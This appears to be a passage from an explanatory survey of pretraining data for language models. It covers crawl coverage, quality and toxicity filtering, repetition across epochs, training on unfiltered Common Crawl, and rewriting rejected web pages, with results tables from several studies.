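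Ostendorff then compared Common Crawl's actual coverage of 5.65 million hosts with their quality, measured by the share of fetched pages that passed the GneissWeb filter, and found a correlation of −0.08. If the unfetched pages on each host are as good as the fetched ones, a single 2024 crawl left out about 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had. Of these pages, 62% were on 6.5% of hosts. News publishers and scholarly archives were prominent among the hosts that could be identified.

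Common Crawl may not have been allowed to fetch some of those pages. In *Mixture of questions*, another mailing-list thread, the engineer told Stegrell (2023) that Common Crawl's database includes addresses that robots.txt forbids it to fetch. If the host counts include these addresses, the shortfall is partly due to those restrictions, especially for news. The study also trained no models, so it is unknown how much the extra pages would help.

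### Central and peripheral hosts

Link structure can still be useful for choosing among pages after the crawl. In *Hubs or Fringes*, Badoni, Chen and Wang (2026) calculated the betweenness centrality of each host in Common Crawl's graph of 13.9 million hosts and 439.6 million links. A host's score is the fraction of the shortest routes between two other hosts that pass through it, summed over all such pairs. Facebook and YouTube score high, while a dance-film company's site scores close to zero.

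Their method, WebGraphMix, gives every page its host's centrality score and draws half the training tokens from the most central hosts and half from the least central. The researchers applied it to the 200-billion-token corpus that Wettig and colleagues had used and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 28 billion tokens from each selection.

| Selection | Average accuracy on 23 tasks |
|---|---|
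| Random choice | 39.8% |
| Highest scores on a PageRank-like measure | 39.6% |
| WebGraphMix | 41.4% |
| WebOrganizer's topic and format mixture | 42.1% |
| DCLM's classifier | 42.3% |
| WebOrganizer's mixture with DCLM's classifier | 43.4% |
| WebGraphMix with DCLM's classifier | 43.8% |

Choosing pages only from peripheral hosts raised accuracy on factual questions by 1.2 points over random choice, while choosing only from central hosts lowered it by 0.3. This suggests that a crawler following only the best-connected hosts would miss useful specialist knowledge. The gains are modest, though, and come from the best of several settings. With a 412-million-parameter model, the best mixture beat random choice by only 0.1 points.

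The gain from combining centrality with the classifier is harder to attribute to links. The paper converts each centrality score *s* into exp(*s* − the highest score) before multiplying or dividing by quality. The highest score is about 0.2 and most are below 0.00001, so nearly every host would get the same value, about 0.82. Unless the researchers rescaled the centrality scores first, the combined score would rank almost all pages by quality alone.

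### What a steered crawl cannot recover

A crawler that follows a quality score has the same biases as the score, including a bias towards exam-like text. A filter with the same bias does less lasting harm because the rejected pages remain in the archive, where a team with a better test can recover them. Reflection, for example, could run a new parser for formulas and code because the raw pages still existed.

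A classifier's scores can mislead a crawler on text the classifier wasn't designed for. Ostendorff found that DCLM's classifier gave non-English hosts a median score of 0.29 and English hosts 0.0005. On the open web, a crawler guided by it might therefore fill its queue with non-English pages that an English pipeline would discard. Craw4LLM's test could not reveal this problem because it used only English pages.

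Small samples also introduce errors. On a host where one page in five is good, three random pages will all be bad about half the time (0.8³ = 51%), and the crawler may then abandon the host. It could return in a later year, but by then the pages may have disappeared or the owner may have blocked it.

A broad crawl also permanently misses pages, since it fetches only a fraction of the addresses it knows, and choosing pages by their links favours well-connected sites. The argument for keeping quality scores out of the crawl is that people use the archive for different purposes. Common Crawl's director told Baack that a researcher measuring hate speech, for example, needs the pages that a model developer would remove.

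Ostendorff suggests reserving part of the budget for broad exploration and monitoring coverage of languages and content types, though nobody has tested this on a live crawl. The loss in yield could be small. If steering finds 7.8 times as many good pages per fetch as equal-depth crawling, giving a tenth of the fetches to equal-depth crawling would reduce that to about 7.1 times (0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 1). Those fetches would also give later researchers a sample of the pages the score had been rejecting.

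## How strictly to filter as compute grows

A strict filter leaves better text but less of it, and long training runs need a lot. DCLM-Baseline, the finished corpus of the DataComp-LM project, contains about 3.8 trillion tokens filtered from a pool of 240 trillion. A common rule of thumb, named after DeepMind's Chinchilla model, is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 20 trillion tokens, or more than five epochs (full passes through the data) of DCLM-Baseline. Its developers could accept that repetition, loosen the filter, or use a language model to turn rejected pages into new text.

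### Over-filtering when text is plentiful

Too strict a filter can do harm even when text is plentiful. Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 40 gigabytes of text each. Stricter filters drew on more of Common Crawl, so every model had the same amount of training text.

A fastText classifier scored pages by their resemblance to OpenWebText2. The filter then kept each page with probability (2 − *s*)^(−*α*), where *s* is its score, using the method OpenAI had used for GPT-3. A larger *α* makes the filter stricter. A page that scores 0.5 has a 67% chance of surviving when *α* is 1 and a 4% chance when *α* is 8. These two settings discarded 41% and 93% of the documents in the whole crawl.

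Average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first as the filter became stricter, then fell. The strictest filter produced the best model on almost none of the tasks, and GPT-3's filter was even stricter, discarding about 98.7% of its data. Gao attributes the fall to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people optimise for it. As a filter gets stricter, it increasingly selects pages that share surface features with the reference set, whether or not they are good.

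To check this, Gao trained a second classifier to recognise book-like text. The share of book-like pages stayed about level until the filter discarded roughly 60% of documents, then dropped sharply. Pages resembling biomedical abstracts began to disappear earlier. The exact turning points would probably differ with other classifiers. Several tasks showed no clear trend. The DataComp-LM researchers later got good models by keeping only the top-scoring 10% of pages, using a better reference set.

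### Quality filters and toxicity filters

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) compared quality and toxicity filters at several levels of strictness in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*. They pretrained 1.5-billion-parameter models on filtered versions of C4, then trained each one a little further on question-answering tasks. The quality classifier came from Google's PaLM model and used Wikipedia, books and selected websites as its reference set. For toxicity, they used Perspective API, a Google tool that scores text for insults, profanity and threats.

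| Filter applied to C4 | Text kept | Change in question-answering results |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, mildest | 91% | +2.5% |
| Quality, second | 84% | +1.0% |
| Quality, third | 73% | +1.2% |
| Quality, strictest | 46% | +0.7% |
| Reversed: best text removed | 73% | −3.1% |
| Toxicity, mildest | 98% | +0.2% |
| Toxicity, second | 95% | −0.7% |
| Toxicity, third | 86% | −1.2% |
| Toxicity, fourth | 76% | −2.0% |
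| Toxicity, strictest | 61% | −2.7% |
| Reversed: least toxic text removed | 92% | +1.7% |

All four quality cut-offs helped on average, and the mildest helped most. But the classifier's scores did not predict which subjects would benefit. Academic and biomedical text scored among the lowest, yet the mildest filter improved results on questions in those fields by over 6%. Results on questions about books got worse at every cut-off, by 2.2% to 6.7%, even though books scored among the highest.

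Toxicity filtering lowered the average at all but the mildest setting. Some of the loss may come from having less text, but that can't be the whole reason, because a quality filter that removed a similar amount (16%) raised the average by 1%. A better explanation is that toxic text, as Perspective API defines it, includes much good writing. In both C4 and The Pile, documents with high toxicity scores had higher quality scores than the others. Books had the most profanity and sexual content of any source in The Pile. Removing the books, which were 7% of the corpus, reduced toxic output by 6.2% but lowered question-answering results by 2.7%.

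Models trained on text heavily filtered for toxicity produced the least toxic language but were also the worst at identifying it, a skill required for content moderation. Models trained with the *least* toxic text removed were the best at identifying it. Longpre and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a toxicity filter based on the model's purpose.

### Training on toxic text and suppressing it later

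Most developers train a pretrained model further before releasing it, so its initial toxicity may matter less than how easily they can reduce it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* by adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abusive content, to a fixed amount of C4. They raised the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in five-point steps and trained two one-billion-parameter models at each step, on 20 to 26 billion tokens.

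As expected, the models trained on more 4chan text mostly produced more toxic text. The researchers then applied inference-time intervention, or steering, which finds the directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to toxicity and pushes the activity away from them while the model writes. The best results came from models trained on about 10% 4chan text. The table gives average toxicity from 0 to 100 on two sets of prompts, along with the loss on ordinary web text, which measures how much steering harms the model in general.

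| Training text | Steering | ToxiGen prompts | RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| Clean | Medium | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| Clean | Strong | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

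With weak steering, the 4chan model is less toxic than the clean model on both tests, at almost no extra loss. Stronger steering raises its loss more than the clean model's, so it is fairer to compare rows with similar losses. With stronger steering, at a loss of about 2.85, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3).

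The proposed explanation is that a model has fewer internal dimensions than concepts to represent, so the directions for different concepts overlap, and changing the model's activity along one direction affects other concepts. In a toy model with 12 patterns and four dimensions, Li, Chen and colleagues found that a rare pattern overlapped with others the most, and that the overlap shrank as they added examples of it. Toxicity is rare in a cleaned corpus, so its direction is probably poorly separated from others. In the full-size experiment, simple classifiers reading the model's internal activity identified toxic text about one percentage point more accurately when the model had trained on 25% 4chan text.

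The benefit was less consistent when the models were trained with the methods developers normally use. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour responses that people or other models prefer, brought ToxiGen toxicity down to 38.9 for the clean model and 27.5 for the one with 10% 4chan text. After ordinary training on example answers, the scores were much closer, at 39.3 and 37.6. These are small models, and the researchers advise developers to find the right share of toxic text by experiment.

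### Repeated text loses value

Gao and Longpre and colleagues looked for the best cut-off at one size of training run. *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) showed that the best cut-off can change with the amount of training. Its experiments used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. One well-known filter keeps the 10% of pairs whose image and caption match best. After 128 million training examples, a model trained on this tenth was 7.5 points more accurate, averaged over 18 tasks, than a model trained on the whole pool. After about 450 million examples, the model trained on the whole pool was ahead, because the other model had by then seen each of its pairs about 35 times.

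They describe this with a formula for a model's error after *n* examples:

error = *a* · *n^b* + *d*

Here *d* is the error that no amount of training removes, and *b* is negative. The further *b* is below zero, the more the model learns from each example. In the best tenth of the pool *b* was −0.18, and in the fourth-best tenth it was −0.10. When the model sees the same examples again, *b* shrinks towards zero:

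*b* on the (*k* + 1)th viewing = *b* · (1/2)^(*k*/*τ*)

The half-life *τ* is the number of repeats it takes for *b* to halve. If the best tenth has a half-life of two, its *b* is −0.09 on the third viewing, and the model would then learn slightly more from fresh pairs in the fourth-best tenth. In the experiments, the crossover came after the fourth epoch.

Goyal and colleagues fitted these curves to each tenth separately and combined them to predict the best cut-off without training on every combination. They predicted that the best tenth alone would give the highest accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph classification test, up to about 100 million training examples. The best fifth would do best up to about 350 million, and the best three-tenths after that. Experiments with 32 and 640 million examples matched the trend.

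The basic trade-off also applies to text, but these numbers don't transfer directly to language models. A CLIP model learns by comparing each pair with others, so doubling the pool quadruples the possible comparisons, and developers commonly train such models for 30 or 40 epochs.

### Repeating a strictly filtered corpus

How much repetition hurts a language model depends partly on the training settings. Muennighoff and colleagues had earlier found that text can be repeated for about four epochs before the returns fall well below those of new text. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) compared RefinedWeb, the corpus left after filtering by rules alone, with DCLM-Baseline, its best-scoring tenth. Ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline therefore contain as many tokens as one epoch of RefinedWeb.

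They mainly adjusted weight decay, which shrinks a model's parameters slightly at every training step and so discourages it from memorising the text. They trained models with 12.6 billion parameters on 252 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, using smaller samples to get more repetition. The scores are on DCLM's combined scale.

| Epochs | Normal weight decay | Doubled | Tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
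| 1 | 55.0 | 54.7 | 54.6 |
| 2 | 54.1 | 54.6 | 54.5 |
| 5 | 53.2 | 53.9 | 52.8 |
| 10 | 48.9 | 52.3 | 51.3 |

At ten epochs, doubling the weight decay recovered more than half of the quality lost to repetition. With this change, ten epochs of DCLM-Baseline gave better models than one epoch of RefinedWeb at every compute budget the researchers tried. Without it, heavy repetition could give a worse model than RefinedWeb, the more loosely filtered corpus.

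Models trained on better text were harmed by repetition no less than those trained on worse text, but they started ahead and stayed ahead. The harm was greater when the model was large relative to the number of training tokens. Fang and colleagues also warn that their result compares ten epochs of good text with a single epoch of the looser corpus. When compute is plentiful and text is scarce, they expect repeating RefinedWeb a couple of times to beat heavy repetition of DCLM-Baseline.

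### Repeating individual pages

An epoch repeats every page equally, but some pages are worth repeating more than others. DCLM-Baseline already repeats some pages by accident, because its builders removed copies only within separate parts of the crawl. In a version built from a moderate number of crawl files, 33% of the documents were near-copies of others. In a version built from twenty times as many files, 83% were, so a model sees much of that version repeatedly in a single pass.

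Widely copied pages seem to be better on average, so the number of near-copies a page has is also useful for selecting text. Fang and colleagues cut the corpus to 138 billion tokens for seven-billion-parameter models. Random selection, which favours widely copied pages, scored 44.4, while removing all near-copies first and then selecting at random scored 41.7. Taking one copy of every document with at least seven near-copies scored 45.8, although this rule discards over 96% of the corpus. Selecting the same share of text but keeping every copy of each selected page scored only 34.1.

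The best approach they found ranked each page by the worse of its two positions, in the classifier's ranking and in the ranking by number of copies, and took one copy of each top-ranked page. This scored 46.1. A more realistic test built a 138-billion-token dataset from only 280 billion tokens, copies included. The best method there increased the number of repeats linearly with quality, up to five. It scored 41.2, against 40.4 both for filling the budget with as many different good pages as possible and for repeating the very best pages five times. The 0.8-point lead is small, but developers of large models now also use some repetition by quality.

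### Training on unfiltered Common Crawl

In 2026, Mohri and colleagues tested the extreme case of using no filter. They sought the lowest loss that a given body of text can produce with unlimited compute. For each text, they varied the model size and training length until the results levelled off or they ran out of compute, tuning the weight decay each time to reduce the harm from repetition. They could not train on all of Common Crawl this way, so they drew random samples of between 670 million and 10 billion tokens. The models had between 15 million and seven billion parameters. They averaged the loss on C4, FineWeb-Edu and Cosmopedia, a collection of texts written by a language model.

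They compared the 670-million-token sample with five filtered versions of itself. Three versions used one rule each (for English, repetition or stop words), one used the full set of rules modelled on RefinedWeb, and the last used the complete DCLM pipeline, which kept 2.1% of the tokens.

With little compute, the unfiltered sample gave the worst models. For the smallest model, it stayed behind the four rule-based versions even after 100 billion training tokens. For models with 330 million parameters or more, the unfiltered sample beat all five filtered versions after enough training, and larger models reached that point sooner. The lowest loss, 3.37, came from a one-billion-parameter model trained on the unfiltered sample. The unfiltered sample even beat the English-only version on English test text, although the English filter had rejected 72% of the sample.

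One objection is that the DCLM version contained only about 14 million tokens, which a large model would soon have trained on hundreds of times. The researchers therefore tried again with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline text, more than the RefinedWeb version contained. The unfiltered sample and the looser filters still did better with a large enough model and enough training.

These results are consistent with those of Fang and colleagues, who fixed the compute budget and trained on the looser corpus for one epoch. Mohri and colleagues repeated each corpus for as long as it helped. When compute is limited, a model can train on only part of the available text, and filtering selects a better part. A model with a very large budget can learn what is useful in the good pages and still gain from the rest.

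### Random strings and shuffled words

To see how much bad text a model could tolerate, Mohri and colleagues added two kinds of junk to the 670-million-token sample. The first was documents built from a vocabulary of 10,000 invented "words", each three to eight random letters long. The second was additional Common Crawl pages with their words shuffled, in amounts up to eight times the size of the original sample.

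Random strings and shuffled pages both hurt the 15-million-parameter model. Most of the harm from random strings disappeared in larger models, and a small amount (20% extra) even helped slightly, perhaps by discouraging memorisation. Shuffled pages helped more. In the 330-million-parameter model, every amount except the largest gave a lower loss than the original sample after about 11 billion training tokens. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, so a model can learn that "France" and "Paris" are connected without seeing a proper sentence.

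The model trained with shuffled pages lost its advantage on the first token of a document, because no earlier text indicated whether the page would be normal or shuffled. The researchers consider this unimportant for most uses.

Wrong information is a different matter. A model that reads often enough that the capital of France is Copenhagen will learn it, however large the model is. Mohri and colleagues derive when a filter would help in such a case. Let *p* be the share of the relevant training text that gives the correct answer, and suppose a filter keeps a fraction *c* of the correct text and *w* of the wrong text. In their simplified model, the filter reduces the loss on that question by:

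−ln(*p* + (1 − *p*) · *w* / *c*)

If 95% of the text is correct, a perfect filter (*w* = 0) reduces the loss by only 0.05, and a strict but inaccurate filter that keeps 1% of the correct text and 2% of the wrong text increases it by 0.05. If only half of the text is correct, a perfect filter reduces the loss by 0.69.

They also looked for wrong text in Common Crawl by searching for keywords from MMLU questions and having a language model, GPT-5 mini, judge whether each matching page supported or refuted the answer. On astronomy questions, an average of 2.03 pages supported the answer and 0.14 refuted it. On world religions, the averages were 5.89 and zero. The study covers only a few subjects, and most of the pages it found neither supported nor refuted the answer. Exam facts may also be a favourable case, since falsehoods about them are less common online than falsehoods about, say, medicine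 or politics.

### The point at which filtering stops helping

The small experiments are weak evidence about a full crawl unless the pattern holds as the pool grows, so Mohri and colleagues measured how long a model must train before the unfiltered sample beats the best result from its RefinedWeb-filtered version. For a one-billion-parameter model, this took about one epoch of a 670-million-token pool, three epochs of a two-billion-token pool and ten epochs of a ten-billion-token pool, so the required training grew faster than the pool. Larger models reached this point much sooner than smaller ones, and an 80-million-parameter model never reached it on the largest pool.

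The researchers fitted two curves to these measurements, one assuming 600 training tokens per parameter, as in DeepSeek V4, and the other assuming four epochs. From both, they estimated that the 240-trillion-token pool would beat its RefinedWeb version at around 10^30 FLOPs. They compared this with about 5 × 10^26 for the largest pretraining runs, a 2025 figure that newer runs may have passed, and with the research group Epoch AI's forecast of 10^29 by 2030.

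Such a run would be more unusual than the total suggests. Training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. Four epochs of 240 trillion tokens come to 960 trillion, so a budget of 10^30 FLOPs would imply a model with about 170 trillion parameters. At 600 tokens per parameter, the same budget would imply about 17 trillion parameters and 42 epochs. By the same formula, counting only the 23.4 billion parameters it uses for each token, Beam's pretraining took about 3 × 10^24 FLOPs, about 300,000 times less than that budget.

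The projection also extends far beyond the data, from pools of at most ten billion tokens to one 24,000 times as large. The straight lines fit the measured points very well, but the researchers found that loss eventually rises when a model trains on the same text more than about a hundred times, so the crossing might never happen under some conditions. Large pools also contain more duplicates than small random samples do. The projection covers only RefinedWeb, not a corpus that a quality classifier has filtered further, and it assumes that all text is repeated equally often, regardless of quality.

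Using loss as the main measure favours loose filters. Nait Saada and colleagues found that a strict classifier can raise benchmark scores while worsening the loss on other text. Mohri and colleagues also tested three easy benchmarks and saw roughly the same trends, but with much more noise. They trained only dense models, which use all their parameters for every token, and did no further training after pretraining. They also used pages collected before 2023, which contain little AI-written text. They expect filtering to remain important whenever compute limits a training run.

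### What Beam's developers chose

Reflection's experiments for Beam fall between these extremes. After running the rules, the team divided its English web text into twenty quality tiers with equal numbers of tokens. It kept only the top few tiers and repeated them as often as needed to fill the training run. Keeping the top three tiers worked best for the smallest test models, while keeping the top six worked best for the largest, which had about six billion active parameters.

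Small-scale tests usually miss the harm from repetition, because a short run can use new text throughout. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes a correction called data-limited subsampling. For each test model, the team reduced the available text in proportion to the length of the run, so a model trained for a thousandth as long had a thousandth of the text. Each source then repeated about as often as it would in the full run. If the team applied this correction when comparing tiers, extra repetition did not cause the shift from three tiers to six. The shift would mean that larger models make better use of mediocre text, which fits what Mohri and colleagues found.

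Since the final run would be much larger than any of the tests, the team kept nine tiers (45% of the tokens) instead of six. This was loose only compared with the test results, because the rules and deduplication had already removed most of the English text. The nine tiers came to about 6.6% of the text the team had classified as English.

The team then repeated the better tiers more often, with the number of repeats falling exponentially from about two for the best tier and averaging about 1.5. For example, the repeats could start at 2.0 and fall by about 7% per tier, to 1.08 for the ninth. The team's schedule was about 10% more compute-efficient than sampling the nine tiers equally, roughly twice the change that the team treats as noise.

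Across the whole mixture, most of the repetition went to technical text.

| Part of Beam's mixture | Distinct tokens | Tokens trained on | Average epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| English web | 5.5 trillion | 8.3 trillion | 1.51 |
| Other languages | 1.7 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 0.71 |
| Code | 3.6 trillion | 8.4 trillion | 2.32 |
| STEM | 2.7 trillion | 5.7 trillion | 2.11 |
| Other | 0.2 trillion | 0.2 trillion | 0.77 |

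These numbers are well below the four epochs at which returns fell in earlier work. Olmo 3's developers kept more of their web text (the top 60% in each topic) and also repeated the best of it more, up to seven times. Neither team published a direct comparison with the other's schedule.

### Rewriting rejected pages

Rewriting provides new text without accepting bad text. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces the approach to WRAP, a 2024 method by Maini and colleagues in which a language model paraphrases web pages in a set style, such as Wikipedia or question-and-answer, and the paraphrases are added to the training corpus alongside the originals. Su and colleagues extended the method for Nemotron-CC, an NVIDIA corpus, by paraphrasing lower-quality pages in the style of Wikipedia and turning good pages into question-and-answer pairs or short textbook-like summaries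 of their facts.

Nguyen and colleagues' own method, REWIRE, gives the model more freedom. It has a 70-billion-parameter Llama model work out the purpose of a page and how the page could serve it better, then write an improved version. The model may go beyond paraphrasing by filling gaps and adding explanations. The researchers rewrote every page in a RefinedWeb pool, trained a fastText classifier to score the rewrites, and kept the top 10%. They trained models with one, three and seven billion parameters on the best raw text, the best rewrites or both. Models of the same size trained for the same number of tokens, so smaller datasets were repeated up to four times. Scores are on DCLM's combined scale.

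| Training text | 1 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best 10% of the raw pages | 28.9 | 36.2 | 42.0 |
| Best 10% of the rewrites | 27.0 | 31.7 | Not reported |
| Both, in equal parts | 29.9 | 36.4 | 44.5 |
| Best 10% from a raw pool twice as large | 29.4 | 36.9 | 42.5 |

Rewrites alone were worse than raw text, but mixing the two was better than using either alone. At three billion parameters, an equal mixture gained only 0.2 points over raw text, and the published gain of 1.3 points came from a mixture of 60% raw text and 40% rewrites. The seven-billion-parameter model gained 2.5 points, and its MMLU score rose from 32.6% to 44.7%. Doubling the raw pool helped less, with scores of 42.5 on the first measure and 35.6% on MMLU.

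About 82% of the selected rewrites came from pages that the raw-text filter had rejected. The quality of a rewrite was only weakly related to the quality of its source page (rank correlation 0.18). This is good evidence that the rejected pages contain usable material, but some of the benefit may come from knowledge that the 70-billion-parameter model adds. In that case, one would expect a large jump on a test of factual knowledge. The experiment cannot separate the pages' contribution from the model's, because it did not include text that the model wrote without a source page.

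The other kinds of rewriting gained less on average. When mixed with raw text to train the three-billion-parameter model, the best Nemotron-CC variant scored 36.8, against 37.5 for REWIRE. Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer version did much better on MMLU, scoring 38.0% against 28.5% for REWIRE's equal mixture, probably because MMLU consists of questions with answers.

REWIRE also takes a lot of compute. Running a model over text takes about a third of the arithmetic per token that training does, so just reading the largest pool with the 70-billion-parameter model would have taken about eight times as much compute as training the seven-billion-parameter model. The researchers argue that many models can share the rewritten text, which would spread the compute across them. They acknowledge that a model free to add material may invent facts, although adding the rewrites improved their models'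 results on tests of truthfulness. *RePro* (2025) uses reinforcement learning to train the rewriting model to stay faithful to the original page. Like REWIRE, it keeps only the rewrites that pass a quality threshold and adds them to the good raw text.

Rewriting mostly preserves a page's subject. Nguyen and colleagues compared the embeddings of 1,000 pages before and after rewriting. They found the two versions much more similar than unrelated pages, though less similar than pages and their Wikipedia-style paraphrases. The pages that changed most had little content or listed unrelated things, as product listings do, and the model made up much of the text in their rewrites. Rewrites of pages with more substance were close to paraphrases.

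Rewriting web pages with a model makes their wording less varied. In samples of equal length, raw pages contained the largest number of distinct pairs of neighbouring words. REWIRE's text came second, slightly ahead of the three Nemotron-CC versions. Wikipedia-style paraphrases also formed a separate cluster when the researchers plotted the embeddings, as one might expect from text in a single style. A model would probably rewrite a page in a regional dialect into standard English, keeping its subject but losing its author's way of writing.

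Filtering the rewrites brings back the usual preference for explanatory subjects over stories or conversation, because the classifier was trained to distinguish DCLM's reference set of instructions and explanations from random rewrites. Polish that all the rewrites share cannot raise a page's score. Nguyen and colleagues did not report the mix of topics before and after filtering, so it is unclear how many of the subjects that survive rewriting also survive filtering.
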